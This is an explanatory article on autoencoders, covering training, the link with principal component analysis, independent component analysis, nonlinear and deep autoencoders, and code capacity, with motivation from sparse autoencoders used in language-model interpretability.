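# Autoencoders: how narrow codes compress data, and why neural network activations are unpacked into wide sparse codes

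## What an autoencoder is and how it is trained

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The first half of the network turns the input into a list of numbers, called the code, and the second half rebuilds the input from the code. The code usually holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot simply copy the input and must learn a shorter description from which it can rebuild the original, at least roughly. Engineers began using autoencoders in the 1980s to compress pictures and sound, and later used them to search document collections and detect machines that were about to fail. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have trained autoencoders on the internal states of language models. These autoencoders use a code that is much longer than the input but consists mostly of zeros for any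 one input.

### The parts

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels can be written as a vector of 64 brightness values, and a document as a vector of word counts. We call the input vector $x$ and the number of values in it $n$. A vector of two numbers is also a point in a plane, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The same geometry holds for vectors of 64 or 4,000 numbers, so we can talk about directions in the space of inputs and the distance between two inputs.

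A neural network transforms vectors in stages called layers. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Training changes only the weights and biases. Most units also apply a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice today is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Networks of the 1980s mostly used the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any sum $u$ to a number between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers add little, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

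An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes the code $z$ from the input, and the decoder computes the output $\hat{x}$ from the code. Each number in the code is a latent, and $m$ is the number of latents. With a single layer in each half, the whole network is

$$z = f(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where $W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Either half may have more layers. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, the code is a bottleneck.

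MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of course notes, suggests that a good short code for images of handwritten digits might record which digit the image shows, how far the digit leans and how thick the strokes are. It also notes that training is not guaranteed to find this description.

### The input as its own target

Most networks learn from labelled examples, such as photographs that somebody has marked "cat" or "dog". An autoencoder needs no labels, because the correct output for each input is the input itself. Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987) noted in *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images* that they had used an algorithm designed for learning with a teacher to learn without one. MIT's chapter classes autoencoders as unsupervised learning, while *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (2025) calls the same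 procedure self-supervised training and describes it as the essence of autoencoding.

People usually train an autoencoder for its code, since they already have the original input. After training, they often discard the decoder and feed the code to another program, such as a classifier, which then needs fewer labelled examples. The bottleneck matters because, with as many latents as inputs, the encoder and decoder could both pass their numbers through unchanged, giving a perfect reconstruction but a code no more useful than the input.

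### One training step by hand

Training needs a number that measures how bad an output is, the loss. For autoencoders the usual loss is the squared distance between output and input,

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 .$$

The average loss over the data is the reconstruction error. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, it computes how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These rates form the gradient. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats with the next input.

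A network with two inputs, one latent, and no biases or nonlinear function is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is (2, 1), the encoder weights are (0.5, 0) and the decoder weights are (1, 0). The code is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 1. The decoder multiplies the code by each of its weights, which gives the output (1, 0). Output minus input is (−1, −1), so the loss is 1 + 1 = 2.

Each output is a decoder weight times the code, so the loss changes with that weight at a rate of 2 × error × code. For both weights this is 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2, so the decoder's gradient is (−2, −2). The minus signs mean that raising either weight would lower the loss.

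The encoder weights affect the loss only through the code, so the gradient for each weight is the product of two rates. The loss changes with the code at a rate of 2 × [(−1) × 1 + (−1) × 0] = −2, because the outputs change in proportion to the decoder weights (1, 0). The code changes with each encoder weight at a rate equal to the matching input, which is 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The encoder's gradient is therefore (−4, −2).

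With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by −0.1 times its gradient:

| | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | (0.5, 0) | (−4, −2) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Decoder weights | (1, 0) | (−2, −2) | (1.2, 0.2) |
| Code | 1 | | 2 |
| Output | (1, 0) | | (2.4, 0.4) |
| Loss | 2 | | 0.52 |

The new errors are 0.4 and −0.6, and their squares add up to 0.52. A second step of the same size would bring the loss to about 0.16. Each step updates the encoder and decoder at the same time, using gradients computed from the old weights. *Guiding Evolutionary AutoEncoder Training with Activation-Based Pruning Operators* (2025) gives the update rule in this form.

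The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates of change along the path from a weight to the loss. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) turned it into a general procedure called backpropagation, which starts from the errors at the output and works back one layer at a time. They noted that Parker and Le Cun had independently developed similar schemes. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the method remains practical for large networks.

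For an autoencoder without nonlinear functions, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, give the gradients for any number of inputs and latents. Without the penalty on large weights that they also study, and with the inputs as the columns of a table $X$, the formulas are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_e} = 2W_d^{\top}(W_dW_e - I)XX^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_d} = 2(W_dW_e - I)XX^{\top}W_e^{\top}.$$

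Here $I$ is the table that leaves every vector unchanged, so $W_dW_e - I$ measures how far the network is from perfect copying. Substituting the example's numbers gives (−4, −2) and (−2, −2).

If the step size, or learning rate, is too large, training can overshoot. A step of 0.5 from the same starting point would have led to an output of (12, 6) and a loss of 125. Rumelhart and colleagues chose the largest rate that did not make the weights oscillate. If all four weights began at zero, both gradients would also be zero and the weights would never change, although the loss would be far from its minimum. Training therefore starts from small random weights. It can also get stuck at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves even though much better settings exist. Rumelhart and colleagues ran into one only rarely in hundreds of runs, but their problems were tiny by present standards.

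If the example network is trained only on (2, 1), it can eventually reproduce that input perfectly, since its decoder weights only have to point in the direction of that vector. With thousands of inputs, the gradient averages over many of them and the weights end up as a compromise among them. For any given weights, all outputs of this network lie on a single line through the origin. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the best such line directly.

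### How much of the data survives

A loss of 0.52 means little by itself, because it depends on the units of the data. The fraction of variance explained removes that dependence:

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the data. The denominator is the error of a decoder that ignores the code and always puts out the mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, a network no better than the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

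Suppose the dataset consists of (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The mean is (0, 0), and each input is at a squared distance of 5 from it. Flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the example network's output, so the loss is the same on both vectors. The starting weights explain 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 of the variance, and the weights after one step explain 1 − 0.52/5, or about 0.9.

### Early uses

The idea goes back to the encoder problem, which Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski posed in 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues gave their network eight input patterns, each with a single 1 among eight positions, and trained it to reproduce each pattern at the output. The network had only three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Three binary units have exactly eight settings, just enough to give each pattern its own code. Training did produce a distinct code for each pattern, but the codes were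 not strictly binary because some units settled at 0.5. Researchers at the time called the approach auto-association or identity mapping, and Ballard (1987) credits the architecture to Hinton and Rumelhart.

Cottrell and colleagues soon applied autoencoders to real data. They trained a network with 64 inputs, 16 hidden units and 64 outputs on 150,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, sampled from one photograph. They rounded each hidden unit's output to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, so each patch needed 64 bits instead of 512. At this eightfold compression, the squared error was 0.676 per cent. The network also did well on photographs it had not been trained on.

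Cottrell and colleagues divided the error by the average squared brightness of the image, which compares the reconstruction with an all-black picture. That is an easier baseline to beat than the mean, so an error of 0.676 per cent corresponds to less than 99.3 per cent of variance explained. A small average error can also hide a loss that any viewer would notice. With finer rounding, the error fell to 0.474 per cent, but the stripes on one man's shirt were lost. Doubling the number of hidden units restored them but made the code longer.

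In 1988, Elman and Zipser applied autoencoders to speech in *Learning the hidden structure of speech*. They trained them on 505 recordings of nine syllables such as "ba" and "gu", with 320 inputs and between two and ten hidden units. Some hidden units came to respond to particular vowels or consonants, though the network was trained without labels for them. Others responded to features that Elman and Zipser could not describe. Retraining from different random weights produced a different set of responses, of the same general kinds. In another experiment, they trained an autoencoder with 640 inputs and eight hidden units on 15 minutes of running speech. To test how much information the eight-number codes kept, they trained a second network to identify the nine syllables from those codes alone. Its error rate was 13.5 per cent, or 5.8 per cent when "ga" was left out.

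A shorter description has uses beyond storage. In *Non-Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (1992), DeMers and Cottrell argued that removing even one dimension can be worthwhile, because the computation many algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Short codes can also speed up search. In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton reduced the counts of 2,000 words in a document to a 32-bit code and used the code as an address in computer memory. Documents on similar subjects had nearby addresses, so a search could flip a few bits of the query's address and look up what was stored there. The search time did not depend on the size of the collection. To get latents that were nearly on or off, they added random noise to the code units' inputs during training, which masked small differences.

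In anomaly detection, the useful output is the reconstruction error. In the mid-1990s Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, tried to predict breakdowns of electric motors from the current they draw. An ordinary classifier that was always right on the motor it was trained on was right only 37 per cent of the time on another, and no one could collect examples of a particular motor failing before it failed. They therefore trained an autoencoder with about 320 inputs and 20 hidden units on only the spectra of a healthy motor's current. It reconstructed healthy spectra well and faulty ones badly, so a jump in the error signalled a fault. When a filter clogged at one of three trial sites, the average daily error rose from within one standard deviation of its training level to more than twenty standard deviations above it.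 Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, built a classifier on the same principle.

### Activations as data

An autoencoder can be trained on any large collection of vectors, whether they represent pictures or sounds or come from another neural network.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through many layers. The vector $h$ of $n$ numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation. In large models, $n$ is several thousand. To build a dataset, researchers run the trained model on a large amount of text and save the activation at a chosen layer for every token. The language model's weights stay fixed. The autoencoder receives only the saved vectors and learns to reproduce them. The loss, the gradients and the fraction of variance explained are the same as before,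 with $h$ in place of $x$. Researchers also record which text produced each vector, so they can later find the passages where a given latent was large.

The practice has early precedents. Elman and Zipser froze a trained speech network, collected the outputs of its 20 hidden units over 20 successive slices of sound, and trained a second autoencoder to pass these 400 numbers through 10 hidden units. Ballard similarly fed the codes of two autoencoders into a third.

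Ballard's codes were also unusual for the time because they were as wide as their inputs, with four latents for four inputs. Ballard also argued for codes in which few units are active at once. If each unit is active for only a few patterns, the weight changes made for one pattern seldom undo those made for another, so the network learns faster. This argument was about training speed and gives no reason to make a code wider than its input.

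Interpretability researchers train autoencoders that turn an activation vector of a few thousand numbers into a code with many times more latents, nearly all of them zero. This seems to run counter to every purpose autoencoders served in their first decades. The code is longer than the input, and without a further constraint the network could just copy the activation. The code also can't contain any information about the activation that the activation doesn't already contain.

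## The linear bottleneck and what it leaves undetermined

An autoencoder without nonlinear functions is simple enough that we can work out mathematically where training leads. The result shows what a narrow code keeps from the data and how much about the code the reconstruction error leaves undetermined. At their best values, the biases only subtract the mean of the data and add it back, so they drop out when the mean is zero.

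### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. Karl Pearson described the idea in 1901, and interpretability researchers now run it on the activations of language models.

Suppose two hidden causes produce an input of two numbers. The first cause, $s_1$, pushes the input along (1, 0), and the second, $s_2$, pushes it along (0.6, 0.8):

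$$x = s_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + s_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The causes are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Both arrows have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. An observer sees only $x$, whose first value is $s_1 + 0.6 s_2$ and whose second value is $0.8 s_2$.

The covariance matrix $C$ lists the variance of each value on its diagonal and the average product of the two values off it:

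$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance along any direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^{\top} C u$. Along (1, 0), it is 1.36. An eigenvector of $C$ is a vector that $C$ scales without turning, and the scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance along that vector. The variance is greatest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying $C$ by (2, 1) gives (3.2, 1.6), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.6. The other eigenvector is (1, −2), with eigenvalue 0.4. These are the principal directions, which are always at right angles to each other, and the coordinates of an input along them are its principal components. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is 2, so keeping only the first component keeps 1.6/2, or 80 per cent, of the variance.

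### Where training ends

A linear autoencoder with $m$ latents reconstructs its inputs best when it projects them onto the first $m$ principal directions. A given decoder's outputs all lie in one $m$-dimensional subspace (a line if $m$ is 1, a plane if $m$ is 2). The best output for an input is the nearest point in that subspace, which is the input's perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the input equals the squared length of its projection plus the squared error, so the subspace with the smallest error is the one that keeps the most variance.

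Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues, and let $c_i$ be the share of the $i$-th principal direction's squared length that survives projection onto the subspace. The variance kept is $\sum_i c_i \lambda_i$. Each $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to $m$, so the variance kept is largest when $c_i = 1$ for the $m$ largest eigenvalues and $c_i = 0$ for the rest.

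The result is a case of a matrix approximation theorem that Eckart and Young proved in 1936 and Bourlard and Kamp applied to autoencoders in 1988. The theorem locates the minimum but does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, addressed this by finding every critical point, where all gradients are zero. If the eigenvalues are distinct and all $m$ latents are in use, each critical point corresponds to a choice of $m$ principal directions, and its reconstruction error is the sum of the eigenvalues of the directions left out. Choosing the $m$ directions with the largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle point, where some small change to the weights lowers the loss. Critical points that leave some latents unused are also saddle points.

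The two-cause data with one latent show why. If the line of outputs makes an angle $\theta$ with (2, 1), and the weights are otherwise optimal, the error is $0.4 + 1.2 \sin^2\theta$. It falls steadily from 1.6 on the line along (1, −2) to 0.4 on the line along (2, 1), with no local minimum in between. But the gradient is zero at (1, −2), so weights that start exactly there stay there.

A linear autoencoder with 64 inputs and 16 latents, the size of the image network that Cottrell and colleagues trained, has about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 principal directions, and all but one of these choices give saddles. Baldi pointed out separately that the lower a saddle's error, the fewer ways there are to reduce the error from it. Kunin and colleagues count these ways exactly. For a code that holds the first 15 directions and the 17th, the only way to reduce the error is to rotate the 17th towards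 the 16th. Baldi and Hornik thought that training was unlikely to get stuck in practice, because updates computed from one or a few inputs at a time differ from the true gradient and so tend to push the weights off a saddle.

They also stated that the main features of this landscape hold for linear networks with more layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth. Deeper networks also have saddle points where the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, but the two-layer autoencoder has none of these.

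### The axes of the code are arbitrary

Baldi and Hornik's minimum is unique only as a map from inputs to outputs. Many pairs of encoder and decoder produce that map. Take any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $G$, apply it to the code, and let the decoder undo it:

$$(W_d G^{-1})(G W_e) = W_d W_e.$$

Every output stays the same, and so does the loss. With two latents, for instance, the encoder could put out $z_1 + z_2$ in place of $z_1$ and leave $z_2$ alone. If the decoder used to multiply the latents by the vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, it now needs $d_1$ and $d_2 - d_1$, because

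$$(z_1 + z_2)\, d_1 + z_2 (d_2 - d_1) = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 .$$

So the data determine the subspace, but the loss doesn't determine the axes within it. The latents may be correlated, lie at odd angles and have different scales. Two training runs can produce the same reconstructions even though no latent in one matches any latent in the other. Baldi and Hornik expected $G$ to look random after training, and gave this as the main reason earlier experimenters had missed the link with principal component analysis. A random $G$ distributes the reconstruction about evenly across the hidden units, so no single unit looks like a principal component.

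The weights may keep changing even after the reconstruction has stopped improving. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies training on small random batches of data. At the minimum, the error on any input is perpendicular to the subspace and hence to all of the decoder's columns. The encoder's gradient depends on the error only through its dot products with those columns, so it is exactly zero on every batch. The decoder's gradient is the error times the code, which averages to zero over the whole dataset but usually not over one batch. Each step therefore adds a perpendicular vector to each of the decoder's columns, which makes them slightly longer, and the encoder's weights shrink to compensate. The network computes essentially the same function throughout this slow drift, which ends only when the decoder's weights have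 grown so large that training with that step size is on the edge of instability.

### Getting the principal directions back

L2 regularization, or weight decay, removes most of this freedom by adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of all squared weights. It is so common that people at first overlooked its effect here. In 2018 Plaut published a theorem that the principal directions can be recovered from the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder, along with experiments that recovered them. The symmetry under $G$ contradicts the theorem, but Kunin and colleagues found that the code for the experiments included weight decay. Their correspondence with Plaut led to the theorem's retraction, and they proved a corrected version.

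The penalty narrows the choice of $G$ because most choices change the size of the weights. Stretching the code makes the encoder's weights larger and the decoder's smaller, and the penalty is lowest when the two are balanced. Kunin and colleagues proved that at every critical point of the penalized loss, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Only rotations and reflections of the code leave the penalty unchanged, so only they remain undetermined.

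The individual latents are therefore still arbitrary, but the decoder as a whole now carries a mark of each principal direction. If the loss is the average squared error plus $\gamma$ times the sum of squared weights, the network multiplies the part of the input along the $i$-th principal direction by

$$1 - \frac{\gamma}{\lambda_i}$$

when $\lambda_i$ exceeds $\gamma$, and by zero when it does not. Take the two-cause data with two latents and $\gamma = 0.2$. The part along (2, 1) shrinks to 87.5 per cent of its size and the part along (1, −2) to 50 per cent. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the second part disappears altogether, however much data the network has seen. Since each direction has its own factor, a singular value decomposition can read the directions off. This standard operation splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Kunin and colleagues tried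 it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with nine latents. The decoder's stretching axes matched the principal directions, up to sign, when the penalty applied to encoder and decoder separately. They did not match without a penalty, or with a penalty on the product of the two.

The loss has to treat the latents unequally for each one to line up with a principal direction. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analysed two ways of doing this. One penalizes each latent at a different rate, so that the least-penalized latent ends up with the direction of greatest variance. The other, nested dropout, repeatedly picks a random position and sets all later latents to zero, which forces the early ones to carry the most information. Both methods have the ordered principal components as their optimum.

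The "eventually" in the title refers to slow convergence. The loss surface resembles a circular valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Gradient descent quickly reaches the floor, where it has found the right subspace, and then moves slowly along it towards the right rotation. This second phase is slower when the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature at the minimum is larger. For an averaged version of nested dropout, Bao and colleagues showed that this ratio exceeds $8(m-1)^2$, which is 648 for ten latents and 78,408 for a hundred. In their experiments on artificial data with 1,000 inputs, neither method aligned the latents even roughly within 50,000 passes through the data once the code was large enough. Nearly all of the decrease in reconstruction error comes in the fast phase, so the error gives almost no sign that the latents are still misaligned.

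Bao and colleagues also found that the latents aligned much faster with a modified update that rotates the code at each step without affecting the reconstruction. Anyone who only wants principal components can compute them directly, so the difficulty is more instructive for networks where no direct method exists. According to *PCAE* (2026), unequal penalties and modified losses of this kind are exact in the linear case but do not extend to nonlinear autoencoders.

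### Two causes and one latent

All this effort recovers the principal directions, but they need not be the directions of the causes. In the two-cause example the causes act along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the first principal direction, (2, 1), lies exactly halfway between them. Writing the best one-latent code in terms of the causes gives

$$z = \frac{2x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{5}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}}(s_1 + s_2).$$

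The latent measures the sum of the two causes. Suppose each cause is either +1 or −1. When they agree, the latent is about 1.79 or −1.79 and the reconstruction is perfect. When they disagree, the latent is zero regardless of which one is positive, and the decoder outputs (0, 0).

A code that followed one cause would do worse by the measure that training uses:

| One-latent code | What the latent measures | Variance explained |
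|---|---|---|
| Decoder along (2, 1) | $s_1 + s_2$, times a constant | 80% |
| Decoder along (1, 0), with the best encoder for it | $s_1 + 0.6 s_2$ | 68% |
| Latent equal to the first cause | $s_1$ | 50% |

Gradient descent would lead away from a code that had isolated a cause, because a mixture of the two causes summarizes the input better. Both causes push the input partly in the same direction, so a latent halfway between them captures some of each.

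A second latent removes the reconstruction error but does not separate the causes. The pair $(s_1, s_2)$ reconstructs the input perfectly, but so does any invertible mixture of the two, including their sum and difference, which are the two principal components up to scale. The same would hold for a true bottleneck, such as two latents encoding an input of a hundred values in which little varied besides the two causes. Training would find the plane in which the causes act, but not their directions within it, because all these mixtures reconstruct the input equally well.

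A linear bottleneck ranks directions by variance. The principal directions match those of the causes only if the causes are at right angles and have different variances. If the causes are at right angles but have equal variances, every direction in their plane explains the same amount of variance. If they are not at right angles, no set of principal directions can include both. Unequal variances can hide this mismatch. If the first cause in the example had a variance of 9, the first principal direction would lie only about 3 degrees from (1, 0) and explain 94 per cent of the variance. The latent would closely follow the first cause, and the second would remain mostly as interference in that signal.

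### Independent component analysis

Separating causes requires an assumption about them. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, with unknown weights. In symbols, $x = As$, where $s$ holds the causes and the columns of $A$ are the directions in which they act. In the two-cause example, anyone who knew $A$ could recover the causes as $s_1 = x_1 - 0.75 x_2$ and $s_2 = 1.25 x_2$. Independent component analysis has to estimate $A$ from $x$ alone, so it assumes that the causes are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other.

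Principal components satisfy only a weaker condition. They are uncorrelated, which means that their average product, once the means are removed, is zero. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes this as independence up to second order, and traces the right angles between principal directions to it. The two-cause data show the difference. Rescaled to variance 1, a step known as whitening, the principal components are

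$$p_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If each cause is +1 or −1, the pair $(p_1, p_2)$ takes the four values $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) uses the same diamond of four points to make this distinction. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers the original causes. However, whitened data stays uncorrelated under every rotation, so the covariance does not determine the angle.

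The angle has to come from the shape of the distribution. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution than the variables themselves are, so the method searches for the combinations that look least Gaussian. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean zero and variance 1 is the average of $y^4$ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian variable. A cause that is always +1 or −1 has a kurtosis of −2, while $p_1$ and $p_2$ have −1. For the mixture $s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ the kurtosis is

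$$-2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta),$$

which is furthest from zero exactly when the mixture consists of a single cause.

The search fails when the causes are Gaussian, because the whitened data look the same from every angle and every mixture has a kurtosis of zero. The method works with one Gaussian cause but not two. According to Hyvärinen, it works when the causes are independent and non-Gaussian, and $A$ is square and invertible. The causes are then identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them up to their order, sign and scale.

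Because $A$ is square, this form of the method can separate at most $n$ causes from $n$ measured values. With more than $n$ causes, different combinations can produce the same input, so no matrix can undo the mixing. Recovering the causes then requires a further assumption, such as that few are active at once. The search is also less reliable than training a linear autoencoder because it can end in a local optimum. Hyvärinen recommends repeating it from different starting points, or on separate datasets, and trusting the components that recur.

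Some causes don't show up in the covariance. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data with two causes that are uncorrelated but dependent. For instance, the second might be high whenever the first is far from zero in either direction. The first cause adds variance along its direction, but the second adds none because they shrank the data along its direction to cancel the effect. A linear autoencoder with one latent finds the first direction, but its overlap with the second is no more than chance. A one-latent autoencoder with a suitable nonlinear function learns weights that overlap with both, although which function is suitable depends on how the causes are related. For example, when the second cause varies with the square of the first, ReLU can work but tanh, an S-shaped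 function symmetric about zero, does not.

On new data, however, the linear network has the lower reconstruction error, because the other network's outputs also lie on a single line, and no line gives a lower error than the first principal direction. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would pick the network that had missed one of the causes. Conde Mendes and colleagues suggest instead testing the codes on a small set of labelled examples whose labels depend on the hidden cause.

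## Nonlinear bottlenecks: curved data and the cost of a code in bits

If a one-latent autoencoder's decoder has a hidden layer of nonlinear units, its outputs can lie on a curve instead of a straight line. With more latents, the decoder can bend a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space in the same way. This makes narrow codes much more powerful, but also makes the number of latents a poor guide to how much information a code holds.

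### Data on a curve

Each point on a circle of radius 1 has the form (cos θ, sin θ), so the angle θ alone describes it completely. If the points are spread evenly, their variance is one half in every direction, and a linear code with one latent explains only 50 per cent of the total variance. If the encoder instead computes the angle and the decoder takes its cosine and sine, one latent is almost enough for perfect reconstruction. Circles also appear in the activations of language models.

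A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat from close up. *Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) starts from the manifold hypothesis, which says that real data lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are numbers in each data point. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) gives the example of a video of a pendulum. Each frame may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, but two numbers, the angle and velocity, describe the pendulum's state.

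One latent is only "almost" enough for the circle because the usual neural networks compute continuous functions, and the angle has to jump somewhere to return to its starting value after a full turn. Any continuous code with one latent gives the same value to some pair of opposite points. As a point and its opposite move half a turn around the circle, they swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign and must be zero somewhere along the way. The two points with equal codes get the same output, and because they are a distance of 2 apart, that output is at least 1 away from at least one of them.

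The network can confine this failure to a short arc, in which the code runs quickly back from its last value to its first. If the arc takes up 1 per cent of the circle, the average squared error is about 0.02, and the code still explains 98 per cent of the variance. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that, in general, an autoencoder with as many latents as the manifold has dimensions can make the average error as small as one likes, even where topology rules out a perfect fit. They prove only that such an autoencoder exists, and training may not find it. In one of their runs, the code of the well-reconstructed region came out in separate pieces, although a connected code was possible.

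Extra latents can help, but not reliably. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) describes autoencoders trained on rotations of three-dimensional space, each written as nine numbers. These rotations form a three-dimensional manifold that fits into five dimensions without crossing itself, yet the networks reconstructed the rotations poorly even with five latents.

### The deep autoencoders of 2006

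An autoencoder needs several layers in each half to follow a complicated surface, and for years such networks were very hard to train. Large starting weights usually led to poor local minima, while small ones made the gradients in the early layers tiny.

In 2006, Hinton and Salakhutdinov got around this by training the layers one at a time. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units that learns to give its training data high probability. After training each machine, they used the activities of its hidden units as data for the next one. The stack of machines became the encoder, and the same weights in reverse order became the decoder. Finally, they used backpropagation to adjust all the weights together and reduce the reconstruction error.

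Their clearest test used artificial images of curves, each drawn from three random points in the plane, so six numbers determined all 784 pixels. The table gives the average squared error per image on three datasets.

| Images | Encoder layers | Deep autoencoder | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 784-400-200-100-50-25-6 | 1.44 | 5.90 (18 components) |
| Handwritten digits | 784-1000-500-250-30 | 3.00 | 13.87 (30 components) |
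| Faces | 625-2000-1000-500-30 | 126 | 135 (30 components) |

Six latents reconstructed the curves more accurately than 18 principal components. A version of principal component analysis designed for pixel values between 0 and 1 had an error of 7.64 with six components. On the faces, the improvement over principal components was only about 7 per cent. Without layer-by-layer training, the network for curves produced the average training image for every input. Better starting weights and nonlinear functions such as ReLU have since made this training unnecessary.

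### Width and information

Two codes with the same number of latents can hold very different amounts of information. If each latent has unlimited precision, the number of latents doesn't limit how much information a code can hold. Suppose an input has 1,000 values between 0 and 1, each written to three decimal places. Writing all the digits in order after a single decimal point gives one real number with 3,000 digits, and a decoder could recover the whole vector by reading the digits back in groups of three.

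Continuity does not prevent this either. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that with fewer latents than the manifold has dimensions, the largest error in any patch of the manifold stays above some fixed size. But the points with large errors can lie in thin strips, such as where a digit rolls over from 9 to 0, so the average error can still be tiny.

The blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) lists what stops real autoencoders from packing many values into one number. Computers store numbers with finite precision, and many encoders add noise that obscures the last digits. The tightest limit is that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, whereas this packing requires an extremely jagged one.

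A simple bound counts the codes that a decoder can tell apart. Suppose every code lies within a distance $R$ of the origin, and two codes are distinguishable only if they are at least $r$ apart. Draw a ball of radius $r/2$ around each code. The balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $R + r/2$. Volume in $m$ dimensions grows with the $m$-th power of the radius, so the number of codes is at most

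$$\left(\frac{R + r/2}{r/2}\right)^m = \left(1 + \frac{2R}{r}\right)^m .$$

The base-2 logarithm of this number is the code's capacity in bits, $m \log_2(1 + 2R/r)$. With $R = 1$ and $r = 0.01$, one latent can hold at most 7.7 bits and ten latents about 77. A single latent could match the ten only if the decoder could distinguish values about $2 \times 10^{-23}$ apart. Doubling the number of latents doubles the capacity, while halving $r$ adds only about one bit per latent. Extra latents are therefore a much cheaper way to gain capacity than extra precision. (A wide code that is mostly zeros needs a separate count, because the positions of its nonzero entries also carry information.)

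### Rate and distortion

Rate–distortion theory describes the best possible trade-off between the length of a code and the accuracy of the reconstruction. The rate is the average number of bits per input, and the distortion is the average error, measured here as squared distance. For a Gaussian variable with variance $\lambda$, the smallest possible distortion at a rate of $b$ bits is $\lambda\, 2^{-2b}$, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter.

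The two-cause data from the previous section show how counting bits differs from counting latents. Their principal components have variances of 1.6 and 0.4, and we now assume that the causes are Gaussian. With three bits, it is best to use two for the first component and one for the second. Each component then has an error of 0.1, so the code explains 90 per cent of the variance. A linear code that keeps only the first component explains 80 per cent, even if it records that component with unlimited precision. With only one bit, it is best to use it for the first component. These figures are theoretical limits, which practical codes approach only by encoding many inputs together.

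### Variational autoencoders

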